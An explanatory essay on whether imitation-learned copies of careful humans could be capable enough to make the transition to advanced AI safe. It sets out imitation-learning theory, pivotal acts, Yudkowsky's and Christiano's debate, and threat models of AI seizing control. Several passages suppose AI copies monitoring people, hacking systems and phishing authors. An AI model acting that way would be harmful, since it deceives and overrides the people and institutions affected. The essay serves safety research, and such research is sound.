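# Whether human-level imitation is capable enough to make the AI transition safe

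## Imitating humans, and what a safe transition to advanced AI requires

Imitation learning trains an AI system to predict what a person would do in a situation, and then to do it. In a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked whether enough human-imitating programs, running much faster than people, could "prevent unfriendly AGI from being made". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and it is unfriendly if its aims conflict with human survival.

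Cohen expected such programs to be fairly safe. He was less sure that they would be capable enough to make the AI transition safe, and he remarked that commenters seemed to take their ability for granted and argue only about safety. Ability needs a separate argument because it is easy to make an AI that is safe but useless. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Google Maps, which is absolutely safe but which nobody could use to avert a catastrophe.

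### How a system learns to imitate

Cohen's proposal starts with a group of people living in a house with a computer. The computer shows them pictures, videos and other material, and they take turns typing responses. What they type counts as their actions, and everything that appears between one action and the next counts as an observation. Over time this produces a long record of observations and actions.

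A learning program then goes through the record and, at each point, uses what has happened so far to assign a probability to every action that might come next. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe how this works in a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Each training step feeds in a past situation and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the action the person took more probable. After many such steps, the developers freeze the numbers and deploy the network. In each new situation, it computes the probabilities and picks an action at random according to them, and the consequences become part of the next situation. If the person would agree to a request seven times in ten, so should the imitation. The network is ordinary software, so its owners can run many copies of it, faster than a person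 thinks.

An imitation learner sees only demonstrations, whereas a reinforcement learner receives rewards that indicate how well its actions turned out (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). A perfect imitation therefore does what the person would have done and no better, which limits how useful it can be. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that much of machine learning already had this form, since translation programs copied translators and image classifiers copied the people who labelled the images. He thought such methods might "simply stop working" as developers scaled them up, so that developers would replace or supplement them, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

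The usual training score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the action the person took. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 scores 0, one half scores 0.69, and 1 in 100 scores 4.6. Lower is better, so the log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Language models are trained on text with the same score. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) as a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning.

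On average, the best possible log loss goes to a system whose probabilities equal the person's own. The amount by which another system falls short of that best score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the imitation takes it, then

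KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

where the sum runs over all possible actions. In words: for each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the person takes it. The result is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree exactly. The average log loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of P, as *Retaining by Doing* (2025) sets out. The entropy measures how unpredictable the person is, and no amount of training can reduce it.

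Suppose a bookkeeper who receives an odd payment request checks it 90% of the time and otherwise pays at once, while the imitation checks 80% of the time. The imitation's average log loss is 0.362. A perfect imitation's would be 0.325, and the difference, 0.037, is the KL divergence.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters for imitations. The log loss minimises KL(P ‖ Q), which is infinite if the imitation rules out something the person sometimes does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the learned behaviour therefore covers everything in the demonstrations, which here includes the bookkeeper's lapses. The penalty for adding something the person never does is small. An otherwise perfect imitation that gives 1 percent probability to such an action has a divergence of only about 0.01. In the reverse direction, KL(Q ‖ P), the same flaw makes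 the divergence infinite.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a bound in that stricter direction. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person, gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and defers to the person with the leftover probability. It asks for help less and less often, and events that would have been very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. In a toy test, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The proof assumes that one of the imitator's models correctly describes the person, which the researchers concede is unrealistic in many settings.

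Fidelity, or how closely the imitation's behaviour matches the person's, also has to last through long tasks. A small error can put the imitation in a situation the person would never have reached, where it has less relevant training data and is more likely to err again. In an older analysis that Cohen and colleagues review, an error rate of ε per action could compound to as much as T²ε over a task of T actions. Foster and colleagues proved that training on the log loss can avoid this dependence on length if the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and the total reward at stake does not grow with the length of the task. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not increase as the task got longer. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when the network cannot represent the expert exactly, the mismatch can grow with the number of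 steps, and no training objective that scores one step at a time can rule this out. Real networks probably cannot represent a person exactly, so an imitation that seems accurate for an hour might still diverge from the person over a month.

### Imitations, emulations, base models and assistants

An imitation of a person is a system trained in this way, whose actions have roughly the probabilities that the person's would have. An emulation, by contrast, is a copy of a mind made by scanning and simulating a brain. It would reproduce the processes that produce the person's behaviour, including knowledge the person never had occasion to show. An imitation learns from behaviour alone and has to fill in whatever the behaviour doesn't reveal. When a commenter asked Cohen whether his imitations would have childhood memories, he answered that good enough ones would, although the memories would presumably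 be false.

The difference matters because some of the most striking examples of what copied people could do involve emulations. An Arbital example describes fifty researchers, scanned and run at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each does about 190 years of work in a calendar week. The example applies to imitations only if they stay faithful to the people they imitate for a similarly long time.

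A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. This is formally imitation learning, but the demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text, including experts and cranks. For the model to imitate one careful person, someone has to indicate whom to imitate, and the model needs enough of that person's behaviour to learn from. Cohen suggested putting an identifying label before each household's entries, so that a system could learn from all the households and still imitate a chosen one.

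Today's assistants are further from being imitations. Their developers start from a base model and train it on examples of good answers, which is still imitation. Then they add reinforcement learning, including the outcome-based kind, which rewards results (a program that passes its tests, say) whatever steps led to them. A common version of the objective balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the penalty is itself a KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* gives the ideal solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

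old probability × exp( reward / β )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives some answer 1 time in 100, the answer earns 1 more unit of reward than any alternative, and β is 0.1. The exponential factor is then about 22,000, and the answer's probability rises from 1 percent to over 99 percent. Training of this sort can make good but rare human behaviour routine, and it can carry a system past the people it first learned from. It also means that the system no longer acts with human probabilities. What assistants can do in 2026 is for that reason only indirect evidence of what an imitation could do.

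### What the imitations would have to achieve

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Current alignment methods are imperfect, and someone may build a very capable system before better methods exist. Imitations of careful people could affect that danger in three ways.

Human imitations might carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Cohen had something like this in mind when he wrote of global coordination and "preventative policing", with imitations monitoring computers and individuals. His guesses at the number of copies required ranged from as few as ten to as many as seven billion. Critics doubt that any system weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act. Arbital uses the term more broadly, for actions that will make a large positive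 difference a billion years later, but excludes raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent, curing cancer, and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Human imitations might instead work on alignment until they found a reliable way to build more capable systems. This is the hope behind Arbital's fifty fast researchers. Running them would not be enough to save the world, since they could fail, but they would have time to check their work while everyone else was in a hurry.

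The remaining possibility is that imitations manage the risks until better systems can be trusted. They might guard computer networks, watch other AI systems and continue routine safety work. This takes less originality than solving alignment, but it only postpones the hard decision, which is the handoff. In a handoff, people or imitations let a more capable successor take over work they can no longer fully check. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust when the AIs could ruin them if they chose to. They have handed over decisions when they keep formal authority but in practice approve whatever the AIs propose. One commenter found the idea of handing over trust hard to pin down, because shareholders already depend on employees who could destroy the company if they all decided to, and few people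 would call that a handoff.

### Ability, need and time

Whether any of this would work depends on a comparison between what the imitations can do by a given date, what the task needs, and when someone else builds dangerous AI. As a rough inequality, the imitations succeed if

date they are ready + (work needed ÷ work they do per year) < date of dangerous AI

If solving alignment took 10,000 person-years of research, 1,000 copies of a human imitator, each working at ten times human speed, would finish in a year. They would have to be ready at least a year before anyone built a dangerous system. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the work can be divided among the copies without losing efficiency and that enough human-level work can solve the problem at all. Both assumptions are open to dispute. If the solution requires an idea that no person could have, more copies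 may not help.

The dates can also change. Cohen saw that his plan would involve persuading every serious laboratory not to run superhuman AI. Success would allow more time, though progress in AI can reduce it. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI more powerful and another in which it speeds up safety work. Imitations would have to strengthen the safety loop before the capability loop got too far ahead.

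Whether people could trust the imitations is a separate dispute. Cohen and Hutter think the risk of extinction from them is small. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control, so a system that seized control and let everyone die would be a very bad imitation of anybody. They also rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the system hijacking its behaviour to pursue separate goals. We can suppose they are right, and that an imitation is as trustworthy as the careful person it copies, in order to see what depends on ability alone. This assumption covers only systems that still behave like that person. Developers who make an imitation stronger with outcome-based reinforcement learning move it towards the systems that Cohen and Hutter do fear, which are agents that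 plan over the long term and are trained for competence rather than resemblance to people.

Even if imitated humans can be trusted, there are three competing views on whether they are capable enough to make the AI transition safe. One is that they would be safe but too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Another is that many copies of careful people, running fast, would be enough. The third is that imitations cannot secure the world themselves and are useful only as a step toward more capable successors that deserve trust.

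## The view that imitated humans would be safe but too weak

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the best-known case that a safe AI would be too weak to help. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that performed one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he does not reject proposals merely because they fall short of perfect safety.

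Most of the list is about whether anyone could trust a powerful AI, but a few points are about what a safe AI could accomplish. Those points matter even if imitations are as trustworthy as the people they copy.

### The argument against weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky complains that people keep proposing to use AI only for some task that seems safe. He replies that a sponge is safe too, but building one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His example of an act powerful enough to stop that laboratory is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this and calls it a mild overestimate of what is needed, but he thinks any realistic alternative requires a similar level of ability.

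A weak pivotal act would be a pivotal act that needs only a system too weak to be dangerous. In outline, Yudkowsky argues that none exists as follows:

1. About two years after one group becomes able to build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to as well. Restraint by the leading groups only delays this.
2. A safe system that leaves the others free to go ahead does not prevent the catastrophe, so the first builders must use their system for a pivotal act.
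3. People cannot carry out a pivotal act now.
4. A system that makes one possible must therefore work out things that people could not work out for themselves.
5. A system able to do that is not safe merely because it is weak. It is safe only if its makers designed it well.
6. People cannot make up for poor design by checking the system's plans, because those plans will depend on facts about the world that people don't know.

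So on this view, nobody can prevent the catastrophe with an AI that is safe only because it is weak, or only because people check what it proposes.

The main evidence that no weak pivotal act exists is that people have looked for one and failed to find it. Yudkowsky adds that there is no reason to expect one, because stopping everybody in the world from building something takes a lot of power.

He also supports premise 5 by arguing that developers can easily train a system only where it can fail millions of times without doing harm. A system couldn't practise burning all GPUs this way, because people would notice the failed attempts. It would have to apply what it learned in safe conditions to very different ones. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), thinks this misdescribes the systems developers will probably build. He expects these systems to learn small tasks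 with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. Human engineers already work this way. For example, they had practised many parts of the first Moon landing, although nobody had landed there before.

Premise 6 looks weaker when applied to imitations. Yudkowsky observes that you could not fully check the plans of someone as clever as you who was trying to fool you. A faithful imitation of an honest person would not try to fool anyone, so the checkers would mainly look for honest mistakes, as people do in their colleagues' work. Christiano also argues that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team on Yudkowsky's list. His claim about checking was among the points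 that divided them most, and one member rejected it for the same reason as Christiano. The remaining difficulty is volume. A million fast imitations would produce far more than people could read, so the imitations would have to do most of the checking themselves.

The conclusion applies only to systems that are safe because they are weak or because people check them. Imitations of careful people would instead be safe because they behave like careful people, and a large group of them might not be weak. For Yudkowsky's argument to show that imitations are useless, premise 4 must hold in a strong form: people are failing now because they lack ideas that no person could have.

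### Whether the task needs superhuman thought

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. People may know how to do something but lack the workers or the time to do it. Suppose a full security review of the software behind power grids, banks and AI laboratories would take 2 million person-years, and that 20,000 people have the skill to do it. The review would take them a century, but a million imitations of them, each working at ten times human speed, could finish it in about ten weeks. The figures are invented, but the example shows how imitations could provide labor the world now lacks without needing any idea beyond human reach.

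The examples in Arbital's entry on pivotal acts support the same conclusion. The entry counts creating the fifty scanned and sped-up researchers as pivotal because their research would not happen otherwise, even though they think no better than other people. The superhuman part of the example is the AI that uses molecular nanotechnology to build the scanning equipment. Developers would not need that AI if they could get a comparable workforce by training on recorded behaviour.

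The same entry shows that safe, checkable work can be useless for this purpose. Its example is an AI that can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which a computer then verifies. This AI would advance mathematics, but there is no obvious way to save the world with it. The entry treats a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which is close to the global coordination and policing that Cohen imagined for his imitations.

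Yudkowsky thinks ordinary human science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Imitations running at 100 times human speed could fit those hundred years into one. But they would not get the retries, because he thinks the first serious failure with a dangerously capable system would kill everyone.

How much that matters depends on what researchers can learn beforehand. Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but he expects experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers a great deal before then. He mentions that researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures. They can also measure their progress against standards for understanding the inside of a network, even though nobody can meet those standards yet. If he is right, a century of fast research would be much more useful than a century of untested theory.

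Yudkowsky has since urged humanity to "back off and augment intelligence before proceeding". He means making people more intelligent, then letting them decide how to solve alignment. If today's researchers are not clever enough to solve it, imitations of them would have the same limits.

His reason for premise 3 raises a further difficulty. He writes that people cannot solve the problem now because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who do not want them to. Extra labour gives an advantage over such opponents only until they have similar labour.

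Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule, though it may be true of the tasks that matter most. Securing software seems to depend mostly on the amount of labour available. But alignment may require an idea that today's researchers would never reach, however long they worked, and stopping a determined rival may require a clear lead in ability.

### Whether words reveal enough of human thought

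The argument so far assumes that imitations would be about as able as the people they copy. Yudkowsky also doubts this, arguing in point 32 of his list that "words only trace our real thoughts". A doctor may write that a patient's colour looked wrong without being able to explain how she recognised it. A system trained on her notes learns from what she wrote, which doesn't include how she recognised the problem.

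He concludes from this that a system that learns only what the words contain will miss most of what makes people capable and stay weak. If the system becomes powerful anyway, he argues, it must contain inner intelligences that figure out what people will write. It may then predict human thought very well, but it is no longer doing human thinking itself.

The training score doesn't determine which of these will happen, because the log loss rewards a network for giving the right probabilities, however it arrives at them. A network could score well by reasoning as the doctor does, or by studying the doctor's behavior and predicting it without reasoning the same way.

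The second half of the dilemma is an objection about trust. A system that used strange reasoning to predict a careful person, and then acted on its predictions, would still do what the person would have done, so assuming it is trustworthy, it is not too weak. It might be expensive or arrive late, since imitating a person exactly may be harder than outperforming one. Cohen and Hutter would probably not find such a system alarming, because they reject a related argument that Yudkowsky made in 2023, which they call the Rational Subroutine Argument. As an argument about ability, point 32 therefore depends on its first half, the claim that words reveal too little.

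Christiano calls that claim plausible but far from obvious. He thought in 2022 that training AI to imitate human thought might be economically competitive when AI began to transform the world, and that five years of progress in language models had moved the odds closer to even. He argues that although language may be a shallow record of thought, a system that predicts it gets feedback almost immediately and may learn much of how to think by doing so. He also points out that there are many methods between copying each step of someone's reasoning and rewarding only the final result. For instance, developers could record a person's rough drafts and abandoned attempts, which would show more of the reasoning than finished text does.

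In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished two ways imitation and problem-solving could be related. A system might solve problems because it imitates people who solve them, or it might imitate people because it has solved the problem of predicting them. He thought the language models of the time were clearly closer to the first, because it was much easier to get useful problem-solving from them by having them imitate a person at work than by setting up a test in which predicting what someone would write required solving a hard problem. He took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the change to the second would come later than Yudkowsky expected. Another participant expected the change to come before AI could infer facts about human brains from broader knowledge, such as how brains evolved, but could not turn this into a testable milestone.

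Language models have since become far more capable, but this does not settle the dispute, because developers train the strongest ones only partly by imitation.

### The conditions Yudkowsky set in 2018

Yudkowsky had examined imitation more closely in a 2018 written exchange with Christiano about Christiano's proposal for amplification and distillation. In that proposal, many copies of a system work together, and developers then train a new system to imitate the group. Yudkowsky was friendlier to the basic idea than *AGI Ruin* would suggest. He accepted that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as that person. He said he would more or less trust Christiano with the keys to the universe, and he believed that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things".

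His doubts were about imitations that fell short of exactness. He wrote that he would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

- Before some other AI ended the world, developers could build AIs powerful enough to learn imperfect imitations of people, and imperfect imitations of groups of those imitations.
- The imitations would remain as good as the people they copied, in spite of the imperfections.
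- Together they would have enough mental power for a pivotal act, and the good intentions of the members would govern what the group did.
- Developers could either trust the AI that did the imitating or find a safe way to combine many AIs they did not trust. The method could not need too much human data or computing power.

He put rough figures on the last condition. He thought clearing even 100 people as trustworthy enough to copy was a lot to ask. Given a convincing plan for using many people who were less trusted, he would allow millions of samples of human behaviour, but not billions. He would accept a scheme that ran perhaps 20 times slower than its competitors, but thought a slowdown of a million times would be hopeless. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the plan.

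If the imitations are trustworthy, they meet the second condition and much of the fourth, but questions of timing, cost and combined power remain. On combined power, Yudkowsky doubted that a huge bureaucracy of copies that each lived for a day could understand something that none of its members understood. Christiano traced the disagreement to whether difficult thinking can be divided into parts, and proposed testing this on simple tasks where their intuitions differed.

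Christiano also agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and his plan did not rely on it. Yudkowsky predicted that any attempt would go wrong in one of three ways. It might never start because it needed too much computing power and data, fail because the AIs doing the imitating were weak, or kill everyone because a superintelligence was doing the imitating. Assuming that the AI can be trusted rules out only the third.

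### Whether safety needs one decisive act

Premise 2 and the third of the 2018 conditions both require a pivotal act, a notion Christiano thinks is misguided. He argues that trustworthy AI could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research and by producing convincing demonstrations of what can go wrong. It could also use up opportunities, such as idle resources, that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow quickly. None of these would have to be decisive on its own. Imitations of competent people could plausibly contribute to all of them.

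Christiano also objects on political grounds. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. Ordinary political influence might fail to win such restrictions, and he admits that countries have often failed to coordinate even when the stakes were obvious. But he thinks political influence is much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive.

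Christiano expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, because its high speed and low cost could make it transformative while it is still worse than people at many things. In the original post, he also predicted that such AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete, but he withdrew that prediction after a reader questioned it. He then expected AI to contribute a lot while leaving plenty for people to add.

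Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts but draws a different lesson from it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he agrees that humanity needs to change course, but he thinks many institutions should make the change together. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. If one company imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act, but several states and companies that each built and installed a part would reach the same result through what he calls a pivotal process.

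In an earlier post, Critch argued that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its own chief executive might come to fear these recruits. Critch thinks a shared process is safer and more practical to attempt, but does not predict that it will succeed.

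Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be open about how frightening such measures are. His reply is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not show that a single actor would handle the same problems better.

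Other commenters on Critch's post addressed the source of the disagreement more directly. One suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which thousands of very fast emulations of the best thinkers would follow AI projects around the world and step in before anything dangerous happened. The same commenter warned that extra steps and negotiations could make a careful project safer but the world less safe, if a careless project overtook it. Another thought the focus on pivotal acts led people to overlook small changes that add up, and gave a planned pivotal act a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution.

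How much small changes help depends on how they combine. Suppose five groups could build a dangerous AI, and persuasion gives each an independent 50 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is only about 3 percent. Yudkowsky's argument assumes something like this, where a single failure is enough to lose everything. Now suppose that ten measures, such as better network security and limits on chips, apply to every group at once, and each removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Together they would cut the risk to about 11 percent of its original level, though none of them would count as pivotal. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same modest labour could be nearly worthless in the first case and very valuable in the second.

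The eight DeepMind researchers disagreed with the need for a pivotal act more than with almost anything else on Yudkowsky's list. They generally accepted that someone has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a few people must do it with a single action. One thought an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. Another suggested using AI to explain the risks and design better regulation, because most of the world would, in this researcher's view, oppose building the most dangerous systems anyway. The group was more evenly split over whether weak systems could be enough, and some who doubted it said it depended on how well people could cooperate. Their answers help show where informed people disagree, but are weaker evidence of which side is right, since all eight worked at the same company.

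Gradual protection also takes time, and MIRI doubts there will be much. *The Problem* (2025), a later statement of the institute's position, argues that AI is unlikely to remain for long near the level of the best human scientists. The birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. With an imitation of a human, more chips would allow more copies or faster ones, but not more capable ones. Developers who kept to imitation could therefore fall behind rivals who did not, and would have only until then to use their imitated workforce for protection.

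## The view that many fast copies of careful people would be enough

How much an imitated workforce could do in that time depends largely on the number and speed of the copies. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen proposed running very many copies very fast. He wanted the people in his recorded households to be happy and to try earnestly to follow instructions, because the copies would then be like them.

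Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, questioned Cohen at length in the comments. Cohen's examples of what the copies might do included ordinary office work, such as writing code, making money, managing other copies and reporting to their bosses. They also included monitoring computers and individuals, hacking into systems and tricking people into installing software. A copy might pose as a publisher, for instance, and get an author to download a file that secretly ran code. People already do all of these things, so the plan relies on the copies doing them on a larger scale.

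### How many copies the plan needs

Dai asked how many copies would be enough, and why. Cohen was "pretty sure" that 7 billion would be enough, or roughly one for every person then alive. He was thinking of one-to-one monitoring, which he considered the most labour-intensive part of the plan. He added that one copy could realistically monitor ten people, so the estimate left some margin.

He also thought that further discussion might convince him 1,000 copies were enough, though he wasn't ready to defend a number that low. That number is easiest to justify if the copies watch only the people who could build a dangerous AI. Suppose there are 100,000 such people. If a copy running at ten times human speed does the work of ten watchers, and each watcher covers ten people, 1,000 copies could watch all of them. These figures are invented, but they show that the number of copies needed depends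 mostly on how precisely the watchers know whom to watch.

Cohen's lowest figure was ten copies, which would earn money and buy the computing power to run more. He also roughly estimated that a cautious team with ten times the computing power of its most advanced reckless rival could run about ten copies by the time the rival's system became dangerous. The team could run many more if it stopped training its system first, because training takes much more computing power than running the trained system.

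A frozen system would need no human helpers, but it would have to cope with unfamiliar situations by itself. In the version of the plan that Cohen discussed most, the system keeps learning, and real people step in whenever it can't confidently predict what they would do. If copies running at human speed needed help with one step in a thousand, 7 billion of them would keep 7 million real people busy at any moment. At ten times human speed, they would need 70 million. Cohen expected such requests to become rarer as the system learned.

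### Growing from ten copies to billions

Going from 10 copies to 7 billion is a 700-million-fold increase, or about 29 doublings. That takes 2.4 years at one doubling a month and 29 years at one a year. The final target makes little difference. If each watcher can cover ten people, the team needs only 700 million copies, but that takes just over three fewer doublings. Reaching 1,000 copies from 10 takes fewer than seven doublings.

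The speed of doubling depends on how quickly a copy earns the price of another. If the team reinvests all its profits as they come in, then

doubling time in years = 0.69 × (hardware cost per copy ÷ yearly profit per copy)

Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $20,000 and each copy makes $40,000 a year after expenses. The number of copies then doubles about every four months, and 29 doublings take about ten years. The last few doublings would be the hardest. At $20,000 each, 7 billion copies would need $140 trillion of hardware, more than the world produces in a year. The copies would also compete for paid work, so each would earn less.

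Ten is probably too low a starting point now. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as current systems. Such companies now employ thousands. If imitations cost the same to run, a team could start with a workforce equivalent to, say, 2 million people. Reaching 7 billion would then take about 12 doublings, or a year at one doubling a month.

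More efficient software could provide much of that growth without any new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply a fully automated research workforce by 100 over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would also cut the hardware cost from $140 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

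It is less certain that imitations would be as cheap to run as other AI systems. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* pointed out that designers have less freedom to make a system efficient if it must closely resemble a person. But even if imitations cost a hundred times as much, one developer could still run the equivalent of tens of thousands of people, far more than the ten copies in Cohen's most modest version.

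Dai argued that a less careful rival could build something profitable with less computing power, because many jobs don't require an accurate model of a person, and could then start doubling its own resources. Cohen conceded this. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, Dai observes that imitations could be faster and cheaper than people but not smarter, which would put them at a disadvantage against other AI agents. He suggests pairing them with predictors that answer questions about the world, and Cohen was happy to add a second computer running such a program to the household. The copies would then have better information but would still rely on human judgement to use it.

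### Why a copied team might be able to work out the rest

Cohen never had a full plan for how the copies would prevent a catastrophe. Some people who think the copies might succeed believe no such plan is needed, because a sufficiently able and careful team could make its own.

A commenter on Christiano's proposal for amplification and distillation thought a trusted team of uploads (emulations of people) running at high speed would solve the problem of AI risk, since it could stop other AIs from arising and work out what to do next. The commenter argued that an assistant trained to behave like a person, without losing what that person valued, would be similar enough to do the same, so the later rounds of Christiano's scheme might be unnecessary. A defender of the scheme replied that the first assistants would not be copies of people and would probably be better than people at some things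 and worse at others, as existing AI is. The commenter's argument therefore applies to faithful imitations, but not to every system that learns partly by imitation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to someone who hoped to imitate how a person learns as well as what the person does. Byrnes asked him to suppose, leaving aside whether it was plausible, that a search through possible learning programs could find one that matched an adult called Joe. In that case, he asked, "aren't we already done?" A team could run a million copies of Joe at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI risk, either through a pivotal act or through alignment research.

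A million Joes at that speed would do 100 million person-years of work a year, or about 2 million a week. They could finish the imaginary security review, which would take 20,000 human experts a century, in a week. Coordination would use up some of this labour, and later copies would add less than the first, but a great deal would be left over.

The other person in the exchange was unsure that anyone could imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do. At 100 times human speed, a copy would experience a thousand years in a decade. He agreed that shorter runs on many problems at once would be powerful, although he expected them to be much less capable than easier kinds of AI. For example, a copy could work for a month of its own time, which would take about seven hours, and then leave notes for a fresh copy.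 This would work better for a security review than for a problem that takes one mind years to understand.

Another of Cohen's commenters suggested imitating AI safety researchers and letting the imitations solve the remaining safety problems. This avoids an objection to other ways of automating the work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people did. If that AI were misaligned, people would do no later work that could correct it. The paper allows a possible exception for research done by faithful simulations of human beings, since this would arguably provide more human input. A million copies of a good researcher could notice a mistake in the plan and change course, as the researcher would.

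Yudkowsky had agreed that a civilization of exact copies of Christiano could do nice things, but he doubted that people could build a more capable aligned mind just by thinking for longer. In another comment on Christiano's scheme, he wrote that "an IQ 100 human will not build an aligned IQ 140 human", even given a thousand years. If there is a similar gap between the best living researchers and the people who could solve alignment, Byrnes's million Joes would fail too. But Yudkowsky offered no evidence for the numbers, and nobody would choose people of average ability for this job. His example also involves one mind working alone, while scientists often solve problems together that none of them could have solved alone.

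These remarks give some support to the view that imitations would be enough, because some of them come from people who are sceptical of the schemes under discussion. Byrnes and Yudkowsky were both willing to suppose that the copies were good, and neither thought the number or speed of the copies would then be the main obstacle. But the speakers were giving their intuitions about what an able group could achieve, and none of them described how it would stop a determined government or company.

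### Whether so powerful a workforce would still be safe

The plan also needs copies that people can trust. For this, it relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that no human has ever gained total control and few would accept extinction. They think anyone who predicts a disaster should justify every step leading to it, because training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from a person.

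One critic agreed with their conclusion but objected that no human has gained total control because no human has been able to. We have no record of what people would do with that much power. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten, given the chance, wanted to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent. He expected imitation learners to be safe mainly because he doubted they would ever be that powerful.

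Part of Cohen and Hutter's case depends on human imitators being unable to take over the world, and anyone who expects the copies to secure the world cannot rely on that. Cohen and Hutter reject the argument that a system imitating human writers might end up in a story about a superintelligence and act it out. They answer that human authors can't produce a plan that would really take over the world, so a system imitating them couldn't either. This is convincing for a single author but less convincing for billions of fast copies working together, which Cohen thought could dominate the world if their owners asked them to.

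The other half of their argument is stronger. Even the critic was fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want to cause human extinction, and copying such people does not change what they want. Cohen told Dai that an imitation might get some human values slightly wrong, but that complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error. He also said that people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, and that their imitations would too. The remaining danger is that good copies might rule badly or help someone else rule badly.

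The choice of whom to copy affects this danger. Suppose one in ten people who seem careful would abuse great power. If a team copies one person, there is a 10 percent chance that every copy has the flaw. If it copies a hundred people in equal numbers, about a tenth of the workforce will probably have it, and the other nine tenths can resist. Copying many people also helps with mistakes, because a vote among copies of one person does little to correct an error they all make. Cohen's system can learn from many households, so a team could mix its workforce this way, but it would have to examine a hundred people closely.

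### From a workforce to a stable world

Dai mainly objected that Cohen had explained what 7 billion copies would do once they were in place, but not how they would get there. Cohen acknowledged that establishing a stable world order would involve more than monitoring. Dai replied that he had been asking how that order would be established, including how human-level hacking and phishing would overcome other people's defences. He was not convinced that anyone could use the copies this way without starting a war they might lose.

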